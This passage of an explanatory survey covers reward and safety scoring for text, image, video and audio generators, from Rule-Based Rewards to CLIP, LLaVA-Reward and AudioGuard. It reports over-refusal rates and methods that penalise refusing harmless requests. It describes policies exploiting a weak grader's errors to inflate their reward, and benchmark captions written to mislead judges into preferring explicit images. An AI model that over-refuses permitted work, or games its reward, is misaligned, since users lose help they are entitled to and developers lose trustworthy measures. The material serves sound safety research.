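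total reward = helpfulness reward + w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + …

To find the weights, the researchers had a model write four responses to each of about 6,700 prompts. For a prompt that calls for a hard refusal, one response was an ideal refusal, two were flawed refusals and one contained the disallowed content. The rules determine which response in any pair is better, so nobody has to label the pairs. The weights then minimise a hinge loss, averaged over all pairs:

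loss = max(0, 1 + total reward of the worse response − total reward of the better one)

The loss is zero once the better response's total score is at least one point higher than the other's. Because the total includes the helpfulness reward, training makes the weights large enough to outweigh that reward where it favours the wrong response, but does little to increase them further.

The table applies this to the request for a poem mocking a colleague's weight, assuming the policy calls for a hard refusal. The numbers are invented, and only three propositions count: "refuses" (weight 1), "judges the user" (−1.5) and "disallowed content" (−4).

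| Response | Helpfulness reward | Refuses | Judges the user | Disallowed content | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demeaning poem | 2.0 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.9 | −1.5 |
| Refusal with a lecture | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.0 | 0.3 |
| Brief, polite refusal | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.4 |

On helpfulness alone, the poem scores highest and the polite refusal lowest, with an average loss of 2.0 over the three pairs. With the weights, the order reverses, every gap is larger than one point, and the loss is zero.

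There are so few weights that fitting them takes a couple of minutes on a laptop. Hand-set weights generally produced more over-refusal, although some made the trained model safer. If the content policy changes, a developer can add or edit a proposition and refit the weights without collecting new human comparisons.

Besides the safety reward defined at the start, the method scores how the model refuses. It also rewards full answers to harmless requests and penalises refusals of them, which directly discourages over-refusal.

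Mu and colleagues compared three policies of about GPT-4's size. All three were trained on helpfulness data, one was also trained on human safety labels, and another was also trained with Rule-Based Rewards. Members of the research team graded the answers without knowing which policy had produced them.

| Safety training | Answers without unsafe content | Harmless requests not refused |
|---|---|---|
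| None | 93.6% | 98.1% |
| Human safety labels | 100% | 84.7% |
| Rule-Based Rewards | 97.3% | 97.0% |

The policy trained with Rule-Based Rewards over-refused 3.0% of the time, against 15.3% for the policy trained on human labels, but it gave some unsafe answers while the other gave none. Whether that is an improvement depends on how serious those answers were, which the percentages don't measure. In a larger automated test, the rule-based policy again scored lower on safety (94.0% against 99.0%) and higher on harmless requests (95.0% against 84.4%). That test used the same propositions as the training, which may have favoured the rule-based policy. All three policies scored similarly on four tests of general ability.

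The reward may not explain the whole difference, because the rule-based policy also learned by imitating the synthetic ideal responses. In a smaller model, skipping that step led to more over-refusal.

These results are from 2024, and the models are no longer current. According to OpenAI's *Improving Model Safety Behavior with Rule-Based Rewards*, the company had used the method since the launch of GPT-4 and planned to keep using it, but rules are hard to apply to subjective tasks, such as writing a good essay. OpenAI has since introduced safe-completions, in which graders score how safe and helpful the answer is instead of checking for a refusal.

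### How far graders and people agree

Studies measure agreement in different ways, so the figures below are not directly comparable. F1 combines the share of a grader's positive findings that are correct with the share of true cases it finds, and a perfect score is 1.

| Study | Grader | Task | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| He and colleagues | Llama 4 Maverick | Rubric items | F1 of 0.515, or 0.728 after training as a grader |
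| Wen, Niu and colleagues | Gemini 3 Pro | Finding broken constraints | F1 of 0.681, compared with 0.744 for people |
| Mahmoud and colleagues | Three leading models from 2025 and 2026 | Medical and scientific rubric items | F1 of 0.794 to 0.813 |
| Mu and colleagues | OpenAI's largest grader | Safety propositions | 93.6% accuracy |

People disagree too, which limits how high these figures can go. When Wen, Niu and colleagues' annotators first judged whether responses met each constraint, their Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.67 out of a maximum of 1. Both people and models were much better at confirming that a response met a constraint than at finding a violation. Gemini 3 Pro's F1 was 0.909 on constraints that responses met and 0.681 on those they broke.

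The high figure for safety comes from narrow questions and a capable grader. The smallest of Mu and colleagues' four graders averaged 43.8% accuracy. The largest was 96.9% accurate at detecting disallowed content, but 82.9% accurate at judging whether a response was a complete and accurate answer. These figures are probably optimistic, because the researchers tuned the grader's instructions on the same 518 labelled responses they used to measure accuracy.

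Rule-Based Rewards use different weights for each response type, so the reward depends on assigning the right type as well as grading the response accurately. An automated system assigned the types during training. Human annotators agreed with 96% of its soft-refusal labels, 90% of its hard-refusal labels and 85% of its labels for requests that the policy should answer. When the system wrongly marks a harmful request as harmless, the reward favours answering it, even if the grader is accurate.

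A weak grader's mistakes tend to raise the policy's score. Mahmoud and colleagues compared GPT-4o mini with the majority verdict of their three leading models on scientific rubrics. GPT-4o mini wrongly gave credit in 19.8% of its judgements and wrongly withheld it in 4.4%. When the researchers trained a policy on GPT-4o mini's scores, the reward kept rising while the leading models' scores levelled off. When the grader was GPT-OSS-120B, which agreed with the leading models 92% of the time, the two scores rose together. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) is more optimistic, arguing that language model post-training is robust to erroneous rewards.

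## How are they scored in images and video?

A program can count the lines of a poem directly, but it needs a trained network to relate an image's pixels to the words of the prompt, so automatic image scores rely on such networks. Chen, Du and colleagues (2024) point out in *MJ-Bench*, a test set for image reward models, that a generator asked for "a blue cat and a red car" may produce a red cat and a blue car. A good prompt-fidelity score should be lower when the colors are swapped in this way.

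### Similarity between prompt and image

The simplest score comes from CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021. CLIP has one network for text and another for images, and each turns its input into an embedding, a list of several hundred numbers. OpenAI trained the networks on captioned images from the web, so that an image and its own caption get embeddings that point in similar directions. The score is the cosine similarity of the two embeddings:

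score(x, y) = (t · v) / (‖t‖ × ‖v‖)

Here t is the embedding of prompt x and v is the embedding of image y. The product t · v multiplies the two embeddings number by number and adds the results, and ‖t‖ is the length of t. If each embedding had only two numbers, t = (3, 4) and v = (4, 3) would give 24 / (5 × 5) = 0.96, a close match. With v = (4, −3), the score would be 0.

CLIP is fast and needs no human ratings. But Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2025) note in *Multimodal LLMs as Customized Reward Models for Text-to-Image Generation* that it tends to treat a prompt as an unordered bag of words. The picture with the swapped colours still contains a cat, a car, something blue and something red, so it may score nearly as well as the correct one.

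### Scores learned from human choices

ImageReward, PickScore and the Human Preference Score (HPS) are CLIP or similar networks trained further on people's choices between images made for the same prompt. Most use the Bradley-Terry loss or something close to it. *AutoRubric-T2I* (Kao, Huo and colleagues, 2026) reports that HPSv2 and PickScore require 137,000 to 798,000 comparisons. The newer HPSv3 replaces CLIP with a 7-billion-parameter language model that also accepts images.

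People choosing between two pictures consider beauty as well as fidelity to the prompt, so these scores mix the two. In Chen and colleagues' tests, HPS v2.1 chose the more faithful image in 70.1% of the pairs it could separate, compared with 59.5% for CLIP. When one image was blurred or distorted, HPS v2.1 chose the undamaged one 93.5% of the time. A developer who uses HPS as an instruction-following reward therefore also rewards sharpness and polish.

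### Object checks and questions

GenEval, a 2023 test by Ghosh, Hajishirzi and Schmidt, checks each part of the prompt separately. An object detector labels each object in the image and draws a box around it. A program counts the boxes and compares their positions, and CLIP picks the most likely colour for the object in each box. The image scores 1 if everything matches the prompt and 0 otherwise, so the red cat and blue car would score 0.

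Liu and colleagues used GenEval to train Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. Like the programs that check word limits, GenEval covers only what it can count or measure. It can't assess a gloomy mood, a watercolour style or an object that the detector doesn't recognise.

Question-based scores are more flexible. In TIFA, another method from 2023, a language model turns the prompt into questions and a second model answers them by looking at the image. For the cat and the car, the questions might be:

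- Is there a cat?
- Is the cat blue?
- Is there a car?
- Is the car red?

The score is the share of answers that match the prompt, so the swapped picture would get 0.5. VQAScore simplifies this to one question, whether the image shows what the prompt describes, and its score is the probability the model assigns to "yes".

A probability can distinguish between images that would both get a plain "yes". In Zhou and colleagues' comparison on MJ-Bench's prompt-fidelity pairs, VQAScore had an accuracy of 63.8% and CLIP 59.5%, excluding ties. When ties counted as errors, VQAScore's accuracy was still 63.2%, while CLIP's fell to 38.1%.

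### Rules learned from preferences

A rubric for images works as it does for text, with a judge model checking one item at a time. Most image rubrics are either handwritten or generated afresh for each prompt. Kao and colleagues instead learn a single list of rules for all prompts from only 256 human comparisons:

1. A multimodal model looks at the prompt and both images, explains why people preferred one of them, and turns its reasons into general rules.
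2. A judge model checks every image against every rule. The probability it gives to "yes" is the image's score on that rule.
3. A regression finds the weights that best reproduce the human choices, and drops rules that add little.
4. The multimodal model examines pairs that the weighted rules still get wrong and writes new rules to cover them.

The researchers repeat the last three steps for up to ten rounds and aim to keep about 20 rules. An image's final score is

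score(x, y) = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + …

where pⱼ is the probability of "yes" for rule j and wⱼ is the weight of that rule. To fit the weights, the regression minimises the Bradley-Terry loss plus λ × (|w₁| + |w₂| + …). This penalty makes every nonzero weight costly, so redundant rules end up with a weight of zero. The researchers also discard rules with negative weights, because a rule that lowers the score when an image satisfies it is hard to interpret.

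The table shows how often several scores agreed with experts on 1,000 pairs of images from recent generators. Guessing would give 50%.

| Score | Agreement with experts |
|---|---|
| CLIPScore | 52.6% |
| ImageReward | 53.0% |
| HPSv2 | 54.6% |
| PickScore | 57.4% |
| HPSv3 | 59.4% |
| AutoRubric-T2I, with Qwen3-VL-8B as judge | 62.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, comparing the two images directly | 70.8% |
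| AutoRubric-T2I, with Gemini 3 Flash as judge | 71.4% |

The older scores, which many researchers still use as rewards, are barely better than guessing on these images. The choice of judge matters more than the rules. With Gemini 3 Flash, using the rules is only 0.6 points better than comparing the images directly, although the rules also give each image its own score, which is more convenient for training. When Qwen3-VL-8B rated images one at a time without the rules, it picked the right image in only 26.5% of pairs, mainly because it gave so many ties. With half credit for each tie, its score rises to 58.0%.

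Checking 20 of the rules requires 20 passes through the judge for every image, which Kao and colleagues estimate takes about 3,400 times as much computation as a CLIP-based score.

Because the comparisons record which image people liked better overall, the rules reward more than fidelity to the prompt. In the list learned from HPSv3's data with the 8-billion-parameter judge, the rule with the largest weight (1.52) rewards realistic and sophisticated lighting, colour and atmosphere. A rule that the image include every requested object has a weight of 0.50. Suppose the prompt asks for a blue cat and a car. A beautifully lit picture of the cat without the car might get probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 on these two rules, while a flatly lit picture with both might get 0.5 and 0.9. On these rules alone, the picture without the car would score higher, with a total of 1.47 against 1.21.

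None of the four published lists contains a safety rule, even though the instructions for explaining people's choices include safety as a consideration. One list has a rule that favours literal requirements "over generic or sanitized defaults". A developer who wants a safety score has to build it separately.

### Detectors, classifiers and judges for unsafe images

Nudity detectors are the narrowest safety scorers. The open-source NudeNet, for example, draws boxes around exposed body parts and gives each box a label and a confidence score. A developer can use one minus the highest score as a safety reward. This would catch an explicit photograph, but it would pass a caricature that mocks a colleague's weight if the colleague is drawn clothed, and it might fail a medical illustration.

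Moderation classifiers cover more kinds of harm. *T2ISafety* (2025) sorts risks into 44 categories and trains a classifier on 68,000 manually annotated images. Others, such as LlavaGuard, take a written policy along with the image and return a safety rating, a category and a reason. Zhou and colleagues consider such models impractical for reinforcement learning, because processing a long policy for every image is slow and the ratings are coarse.

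The coarseness matters because a classifier that labels two images "unsafe" gives the policy no extra reward for producing the milder one. On MJ-Bench's safety pairs, LlavaGuard was right 90.9% of the time when it rated the two images differently, but its accuracy was only 5.6% when ties counted as errors. It can still be a good filter, since it scored 84.5 at recognising unsafe images in a separate set.

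A general multimodal model can also act as a judge. Chen and colleagues told their judges to look for hate, violence, self-harm, sexual content, shocking visuals and illegal activity, and then to rate the image. The results depended heavily on the rating scale. On pairs involving crime, shocking scenes or disgust, GPT-4o favoured the safer image 92.1% of the time on a scale from 0 to 10, 84.3% on a scale from 0 to 5, and 46.1% with five verbal grades from "Extremely Poor" to "Outstanding". The verbal scale has almost as many steps as the 0 to 5 scale, so coarseness alone can't explain the drop between them.

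The order of the images can also affect the result. InternVL, an open model, chose the first image 89% of the time when judging image quality.

### Why CLIP favoured the harmful picture

Each item in MJ-Bench consists of a prompt and two images, one of which is better for a reason that human reviewers confirmed. The 2024 version covers prompt fidelity, safety, image quality and bias, and a later version adds composition and visualisation.

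For about 100 pairs on crime, shocking scenes and disgust, the researchers started with prompts likely to produce harmful images. GPT-4 Turbo removed the one or two worst words from each prompt, and an image generator made one picture from the original and one from the cleaned version. For 472 pairs on nudity, they collected explicit images, located the exposed areas with NudeNet, and made the safe versions by using another model to paint clothing or other objects over those areas.

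The table shows how often each scorer picked the better image. The first two columns of figures leave out ties, so random guessing would score 50%.

| Scorer | Prompt fidelity | Safety | Safety, with ties as errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 59.5% | 33.3% | 12.7% |
| ImageReward | 64.7% | 38.7% | 24.9% |
| HPS v2.1 | 70.1% | 41.3% | 18.8% |
| PickScore | 64.6% | 42.2% | 37.2% |
| Aesthetics | 52.7% | 53.6% | 27.0% |
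| BLIP-2 | 38.8% | 65.6% | 44.0% |
| GPT-4o | 62.5% | 100.0% | 35.3% |

CLIP gave the safer image the higher score in only 33.3% of the pairs it scored differently. Chance would give about 50%, so CLIP's scores were biased towards the harmful image.

The likely cause is the prompt. For the nudity pairs, a multimodal model wrote captions to serve as prompts. In 177 of these pairs, it had instructions to word the caption so that a judge would prefer the explicit image, for example by describing it as a Renaissance painting of a woman in a revealing stance. CLIP measures only how well an image matches its text, so if the text describes a naked figure, the explicit image matches better than the covered one. GPT-4o received the same kind of prompt, but it also had instructions to judge safety, which CLIP did not.

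The rest of the table fits this explanation. ImageReward, HPS v2.1 and PickScore, which had no instructions to judge safety either, were above chance on prompt fidelity and below chance on safety. Aesthetics, which rates beauty without using the prompt, was near chance on both. BLIP-2 tended to choose the less faithful image and chose the safer one 65.6% of the time.

Chen and colleagues also break the results down by type of harm. CLIP chose the safer image in 94.4% of the pairs on crime, shocking scenes and disgust. On nudity, it did so in 20.8% of obvious cases, 16.6% of subtle ones and 4.5% of those with deliberately misleading captions. Chen and colleagues do not specify whether the scorers were given the original or the cleaned prompt for the first group. Using the cleaned prompt could explain the 94.4%, because the safe image came from that prompt and should match it better.

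These detailed figures need some caution because the paper gives CLIP's average on nudity as 7.9%, while the scores and sizes of the three groups imply about 14%. The prompt may also not be the only cause of the low scores. Aesthetics did badly on obvious and subtle nudity too (14.6% and 14.2%), perhaps because painting over part of a picture makes it look less natural.

A fidelity score can't replace a safety score, because when a prompt asks for a cruel caricature, the cruellest accurate drawing gets the highest fidelity score.

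### LLaVA-Reward and other newer judges

GPT-4o gave both images the same rating in nearly two thirds of the safety pairs and ranked the rest correctly. LLaVA-Reward (Zhou et al., 2025) is designed to give finer scores. It builds on a single multimodal language model and scores prompt fidelity, visual flaws, safety and overall preference. The smaller version uses Phi-3.5-vision, which has 4.2 billion parameters.

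The researchers leave the base model's weights unchanged and train a low-rank adapter (LoRA) for each criterion, a small set of extra weights that modifies the model's internal calculations. To score safety, a developer loads the safety adapter and gives the model the prompt and the image. The model passes its final internal state to a reward head, which uses the image features again and outputs a number rather than a written verdict. Loading another adapter gives another criterion's score. The trained parts add about 8% to the number of parameters.

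This design falls between the shared and separate reward models described earlier. A developer stores one large model instead of several, and can retrain the safety adapter without changing the fidelity adapter. But each adapter changes the base model's internal computation, so each score needs its own pass through the model, and the design saves memory more than computing time.

The training data can also differ by criterion. A prompt-fidelity model is trained on preference pairs with the Bradley-Terry loss, while a safety model can be trained on single images labelled safe or unsafe. The safety loss treats σ(s) as the probability that an image with score s is safe. A score of zero then means a 50% chance, so zero separates images that are probably safe from those that are probably unsafe, as it separates safe from unsafe outputs in a cost model.

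On MJ-Bench's safety pairs, the 4.2-billion-parameter version was right 92.1% of the time with ties excluded and 55.2% with ties counted as errors. An 8.2-billion-parameter version scored 93.6% and 59.2%. Both were less accurate than GPT-4o on the pairs they did not tie, but they tied many fewer. Without the reward head's second access to the image, the smaller model's safety figures fell to 81.1% and 39.7%, while its accuracy on prompt fidelity rose slightly, from 66.2% to 68.6%.

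Since more than four fifths of the safety pairs involve nudity, these results show little about other harms. A newer study, *Multimodal Safety Evaluation of Vision-Language Models in Japanese* (2026), used GPT-4o and a Gemini 3 model to grade written answers to questions about images. Without a reference answer, these judges caught only 24% to 34% of the safety violations that people had found. The Gemini judge also rated every model more favourably than people did. Grading generated pictures is a different task, but a safety reward that missed two thirds of violations would be a weak defence there too.

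### Scoring video

The easiest way to score a video is to apply an image score to a few frames and average the results. Averaging loses the order of events. A clip of a cat jumping onto a car contains much the same frames as a clip of a cat jumping off it, so the average can't show whether the clip matches the user's request.

The main collection of human judgements on both qualities is *SafeSora* (Dai, Chen and colleagues, 2024), which has 14,711 prompts, 57,333 generated videos and 51,691 preference annotations. For each pair of videos generated from the same prompt, annotators chose the more helpful one after comparing them on instruction following, correctness, informativeness and aesthetics. They separately chose the safer one after checking each video against 12 categories of harm. The videos came from generators such as Pika and VideoCrafter2, which later systems have outperformed.

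Instruction following had a correlation of 0.85 with overall helpfulness, the highest of the four qualities, so findings about helpfulness should carry over to instruction following better in video than in text. Part of the correlation may come from the procedure, since annotators had just judged instruction following when they made the overall choice.

On prompts that could lead to harmful videos, 53.39% of the helpfulness preferences contradicted the harmlessness preference. Two unrelated choices between the same videos would disagree about half the time, so the figure is only slightly higher than chance. Knowing which video is more helpful therefore gives almost no information about which is safer, which is a good reason to label safety separately. Dai, Chen and colleagues present the figure as confirmation that the two goals conflict, but it doesn't show that the more helpful video is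 usually the more harmful one.

The conflict may have been mild because the generators were weak. The researchers suggest the models sometimes failed to show the harmful content the prompt described. A generator that follows prompts more closely would fail this way less often, which could make the conflict stronger.

Annotators rated each video together with its prompt, because a video that is harmless alone can be harmful as a response to some prompts. For example, a video of pigs at a trough is unobjectionable if the user asked for farm animals but insulting if the user asked for "my overweight colleague at lunch". A nudity detector, or any other scorer that receives only the video, would give it the same score in both cases.

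The prompt alone doesn't determine whether a video is harmful. About 49% of the prompts in SafeSora were potentially harmful, but annotators found harm in only 24% of the prompt-video combinations. A safety scorer therefore needs the prompt as context for interpreting the video. CLIP instead uses the prompt as a target to match, so giving it a harmful prompt makes the outputs it selects less safe.

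Automatic judges have had trouble with these comparisons. Dai, Chen and colleagues gave GPT-4o up to ten frames from the videos and compared its judgements with the annotators'. GPT-4o agreed well with them on whether a video was harmful, which a single frame often shows. Its agreement on which video was better was low and moved towards chance as the number of frames increased.

Tong, Wang and colleagues (2025) found a similar gap in *MJ-Video*, which introduces a test set and a reward model for video. Gemini 1.5 Flash correctly rated 83.64% of videos as good or bad on safety, but in pairs where people judged one video safer, it never scored that video higher. There were probably few safety comparisons, since the other models' results are mostly simple fractions such as one in six or one in four.

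Tong and colleagues built their own reward model from a 2-billion-parameter video model. It gives 28 detailed scores, grouped into prompt fidelity, safety, visual detail, consistency and bias. People had rated the training videos on each of the 28 points. A small network uses the prompt and the video to set how much each group counts towards the overall score. Tong and colleagues report a 17.58% improvement over existing judges in predicting overall preferences. The weights always add up to 1, so an unsafe video can still get a high overall score if the network gives safety a small weight for that video. Developers can check for this using the separate safety score.

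## How are they scored in audio?

Like video, audio unfolds over time, so a prompt-fidelity score has to detect the order of events as well as their presence. The other requirements depend on the task. A sound-effects generator must produce the sounds in a prompt such as "a dog barks, then thunder rolls". A music generator must match a description of genre, instruments, tempo or mood. A text-to-speech generator must say the given words, often in a requested voice or style.

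### Sound effects: similarity and questions

The usual score for sound effects is CLAP, an audio counterpart of CLIP that likewise compares the embeddings of the prompt and the audio clip. *Resonate* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that most earlier work on training sound-effects generators with preferences relied on CLAP, usually to choose the better and worse clips for preference pairs.

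CLAP also shares CLIP's main weakness. It has trouble distinguishing a dog barking before thunder from thunder before a dog barking, as Kuan, Chang and Lee (2026) point out in *AQAScore*. Their alternative resembles the question-based scores for pictures. They play the clip to an audio language model, which accepts sound as well as text, and ask whether it contains the sound events in the prompt. The score compares the probabilities that the model gives to "yes" and "no" as its answer:

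score(x, y) = p(yes) / (p(yes) + p(no))

Suppose the prompt is "a dog barks, then thunder rolls" and a clip contains both sounds. The model might give "yes" a probability of 0.72 and "no" 0.08, with the remaining 0.20 spread over other words. The score is then 0.72 / (0.72 + 0.08) = 0.90. For a clip with the dog but no thunder, the probabilities might be 0.18 for "yes" and 0.54 for "no", so the score is 0.18 / (0.18 + 0.54) = 0.25. Dividing by the sum removes the effect of the other words, so the score always runs from 0 to 1.

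Kuan, Chang and Lee compared several scores with people's ratings of how well clips matched their prompts. The table shows each score's Pearson correlation with two sets of ratings. A correlation of 1 means that the score and the ratings rise together in a straight line, and 0 means that they have no linear relationship.

| Score | RELATE ratings | PAM ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Best version of CLAP | 0.448 | 0.472 |
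| Gemini 2.5 Pro, asked for a rating | 0.397 | 0.330 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, asked for a rating | 0.435 | 0.450 |
| AQAScore with Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 0.544 | 0.518 |
| AQAScore with Audio Flamingo 3 Chat | 0.300 | 0.381 |

With the same Qwen model, using the probability of "yes" worked better than asking for a rating, probably because a rating has only a few possible values. But the method's performance depends heavily on the model. With the chat version of Audio Flamingo 3, it did worse than every version of CLAP in the comparison. Even the best correlations leave most of the variation in human ratings unexplained. The method also needs access to the model's probabilities, so with Gemini the researchers could only ask for ratings.

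### Checking each sound and the order

A single question about the whole prompt can hide which part of it the clip got wrong. Kuan, Kim and colleagues (2026) split the question up in *Improving Text-to-Audio Instruction Following*. Their judge model decides whether each requested sound is present and then puts the sounds in order. This gives two scores:

- **Presence:** the share of requested sounds that the clip contains.
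- **Order:** Kendall's correlation between the order in the clip and the order in the prompt.

If a prompt asks for rain, a door and passing cars, in that order, a clip with the door and the cars swapped gets a presence score of 1. Two of its three pairs of sounds are in the right order and one is not, so its order score is (2 − 1) / 3 = 0.33.

The researchers generated several clips for each prompt and built preference pairs from them. The preferred clip had to be perfect on both scores, and the rejected one was missing a sound or had sounds in the wrong order. They then trained the generator TangoFlux with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which raises the probability of the preferred output in each pair relative to the rejected one and doesn't need a separate reward model.

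On prompts with three sounds, the share of clips with every sound in the right order rose from 32.8% to 55.0%. When CLAP chose the pairs instead, the share rose only to 37.3%. Having the judge write a caption and comparing it with the prompt did little better (37.9%), perhaps because a one-sentence caption leaves out minor sounds. Prompts with four sounds remained difficult, and the share rose only from 7.6% to 18.4%.

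A 3-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-Omni judged the training clips, and the 7-billion-parameter version produced these results. The two models may make some of the same errors, but human ratings also support the method. Listeners gave the original generator an average of 3.39 for relevance to the prompt, the CLAP-trained version 3.55 and the new version 4.28. Their ratings of overall quality hardly differed. In a separate check of 150 generated clips, people agreed with the AI judgements on 89.8% of individual sounds.

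On real recordings from AudioCaps, a collection of captioned sounds, the training judge got both the sounds and their order right in only 45.7% of clips. Its judgements were still good enough to produce useful preference pairs.

### Reinforcement learning with AQAScore

Li and colleagues used AQAScore directly as a reward. They first trained Resonate, a generator with 470 million parameters, on about 10,000 hours of captioned audio. They then applied Flow-GRPO, the reinforcement-learning method described earlier for images. For each prompt, the policy generated 24 clips, and Qwen2.5-Omni scored them. Each clip's advantage, which determines how strongly training favours it, was

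advantage = (clip's reward − group average) / group standard deviation

The update therefore makes clips that beat the group average more likely. The researchers ran 1,000 training steps with a drift penalty of 0.04 and used a different model, Qwen3-Omni, to calculate the AQAScores below. Production quality is an automatic estimate of how well a clip is recorded and mixed.

| Training after the first stage | AQAScore | CLAP | Production quality |
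|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.651 | 0.458 | 5.923 |
| DPO | 0.676 | 0.462 | 5.924 |
| Reinforcement learning with CLAP | 0.711 | 0.479 | 6.063 |
| Reinforcement learning with AQAScore | 0.737 | 0.476 | 6.064 |

Both reinforcement-learning runs also improved production quality, although neither reward measures it directly. Changing the training method mattered more than changing the reward. Reinforcement learning with the older CLAP reward already achieved about 70% of the total gain in AQAScore. The comparison also favours the AQAScore reward, because training and testing use the same question and the two Qwen models may make similar mistakes.

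Ten audio experts rated clips the model generated before and after it was trained with AQAScore as the reward. The average rating for relevance rose from 3.37 to 3.83 out of 5, and for overall quality from 3.44 to 3.86. The experts heard only ten clips from each system, and Li and colleagues report no listener ratings for the version trained with CLAP. The evidence that reinforcement learning helped is therefore stronger than the evidence that AQAScore is a better reward than CLAP.

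### Balancing fidelity with sound quality

A clip can contain the right sounds and still be muffled or distorted. Jung, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *SCORE*, therefore combine CLAP with the production-quality score. The two have very different ranges. CLAP scores lie between 0 and 1, while production quality runs from 0 to 10 and is mostly between 5 and 7. The researchers standardise each raw score s with its average μ and standard deviation σ on a set of training clips, and then take a weighted sum:

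z = (s − μ) / σ

combined score = α × z(CLAP) + (1 − α) × z(quality)

Suppose CLAP has an average of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.1, and quality has an average of 6 and a standard deviation of 0.5. Clip A scores 0.7 on CLAP and 6.0 on quality, and clip B scores 0.5 and 6.5. B has the higher raw total, 7.0 to 6.7. After standardisation, which measures each score in standard deviations from its average, A scores 2 on CLAP and 0 on quality, and B scores 0 and 1. With α = 0.5, A then ranks higher, 1.0 to 0.5.

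Jung and colleagues used this score to choose among clips from an existing generator, EzAudio, not to train one. In the simpler method, they generated several clips and kept the highest-scoring one. In the other, called EvoSearch, they also compared clips while the generator was still removing noise from them, and continued with slightly altered copies of the best ones.

| How the clip was chosen | CLAP | Production quality |
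|---|---|---|
| No selection | 0.65 | 5.73 |
| Best on CLAP alone | 0.72 | 5.81 |
| Best on quality alone | 0.67 | 6.32 |
| Best on the combined score (α = 0.5) | 0.71 | 6.21 |
| EvoSearch, α = 0.25 | 0.69 | 6.47 |
| EvoSearch, α = 0.5 | 0.72 | 6.34 |
| EvoSearch, α = 0.75 | 0.74 | 6.09 |

Selecting on one score barely improved the other, while the combined score improved both. Changing α shifted the balance between them as intended. Standardising the scores was not always essential, because adding each clip's ranks on the two scores gave almost the same result (0.70 and 6.21) when the researchers simply kept the best finished clip.

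### Music

A text-audio embedding can score whether a music clip matches a request such as slow piano jazz, and a program can estimate the tempo. Neither measures whether the music is good, which listeners often disagree about. MusicRL, a 2024 system from Google, trained the music generator MusicLM with two designed rewards, one for matching the text and one for audio quality. Google also collected 300,000 comparisons from users and trained a reward model on them. Users choosing between two pieces may care more about the melody than about the prompt, so the model's score mixes instruction following with taste, as HPS and PickScore do for pictures.

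### Speech: words, style and emotion

For speech, the first requirement is that the generator say the right words. A speech recogniser transcribes the clip, and a program compares the transcript with the intended text:

word error rate = (wrong words + missing words + added words) / words in the intended text

If the text is "please leave the parcel by the back door" and the transcript is "please leave a parcel by the door", one word is wrong and one is missing. The text has eight words, so the word error rate is 2 / 8 = 0.25. Lower is better, so a developer can use one minus the rate as a reward.

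*DeepOmni* (2025), a paper on a speech assistant, uses word error rate to build preference pairs. The researchers had the model paraphrase passages of text aloud, generating several recordings, and transcribed them with OpenAI's Whisper. They ranked the recordings by word error rate and trained the model with DPO to prefer those with fewer errors. They wanted to reduce mispronunciations and made-up words, which they attribute to mistakes in the original training data.

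Word error rate doesn't measure how the words sound, so a flat reading of a birthday message gets the same score as a cheerful one. A recogniser may also make more mistakes on a whisper or a strong accent. If the user asked for a whisper, a recording that ignores the request may therefore score better than one that follows it.

Style therefore needs its own score. An emotion classifier can return the probability that a voice is sad, or a developer can ask an audio language model whether the speaker sounds sad and compare the probabilities of "yes" and "no", as in AQAScore. Kuan, Chang and Lee list recent studies that use audio language models to judge speaking style and how well text-to-speech systems follow instructions. The judge may rely on the words instead of the voice and rate a cheerful reading of bad news as sad. Developers can check for this by having the judge compare recordings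 of the same sentence spoken with different emotions.

### Harm in the words and harm in the sound

A developer can transcribe a clip and apply any of the text safety scores to the transcript. This would catch a spoken insult about a colleague's weight, but it would miss the insult in a polite introduction of the colleague with pig noises in the background, because the transcript omits the noises. It also omits whose voice is speaking and the tone, which can turn "I know where you live" from a friendly remark into a threat.

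*AudioGuard* (Kang, Fang and Li, 2026) describes a guardrail classifier with separate parts for words and sound. The first part transcribes speech with Whisper, then uses a small language model to label the text as safe or assign it to one of 15 categories of harm. The second part analyzes the recording directly to detect the voices of children and more than 6,000 public figures, as well as sounds such as gunfire, screams and breaking glass. Each part returns scores between 0 and 1.

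Written rules then combine the scores. One rule might block a clip if the scores for "public figure's voice" and "misinformation" are both at least 0.5. A fake election announcement in a politician's voice might score 0.8 and 0.7, so the rule would block it. The same announcement in an unfamiliar voice might score 0.1 for "public figure's voice", so this rule would allow it, although a stricter rule about misinformation could still block it. Developers can change the rules for a new content policy without retraining either part.

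Kang and colleagues tested the system on speech clips whose danger often depended on both the voice and the words. The table shows accuracy on each task and the share of clips on which a system got both tasks right.

| System | Spoken content | Voice and sound | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Audio | 0.846 | 0.289 | 0.289 |
| Gemini 3 | 0.934 | 0.357 | 0.357 |
| AudioGuard | 0.936 | 0.832 | 0.832 |

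The general models judged the words well but did poorly on the voice, where the test put them at a disadvantage. To get the voice right, they had to name the celebrity, answer "Child" or answer "Unknown Speaker" in an exact format, whereas AudioGuard's waveform part was trained specifically to recognise voices. A general model may therefore have noticed something suspicious but scored low because it could not name the speaker.

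Some of the published figures are also inconsistent. On another set of clips, AudioGuard's accuracy is 0.790 for voice and sound alone but 0.890 for getting both parts right, which is impossible if the two figures cover the same clips and the same system. For clips without speech, where only the sound counts, the paper gives Gemini 3's accuracy as both 0.749 and 0.573. The general finding that a transcript isn't enough is still convincing, because a transcript cannot capture the sound of a gunshot or a child's voice, but the size of AudioGuard's lead is less certain.

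Neither part has a category for tone. A threat made only by tone of voice could therefore pass both.

Tests that use written prompts read aloud by a computer voice can also make audio safety look easier than it is. In *OMNIGUARD*, Zhu, Wen and colleagues (2025) trained a guardrail classifier for text, images, video and audio. The 7-billion-parameter version had an F1 of 0.878 on safety prompts converted to speech, but only 0.437 on MuTox, a collection of speech labelled for toxicity. The mix of safe and unsafe clips affects F1 and may explain part of the gap. But accuracy also fell, from 89.2% to 75.4%, so a safety reward that works on synthetic readings may be much weaker on other speech.

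### Imitating a real voice

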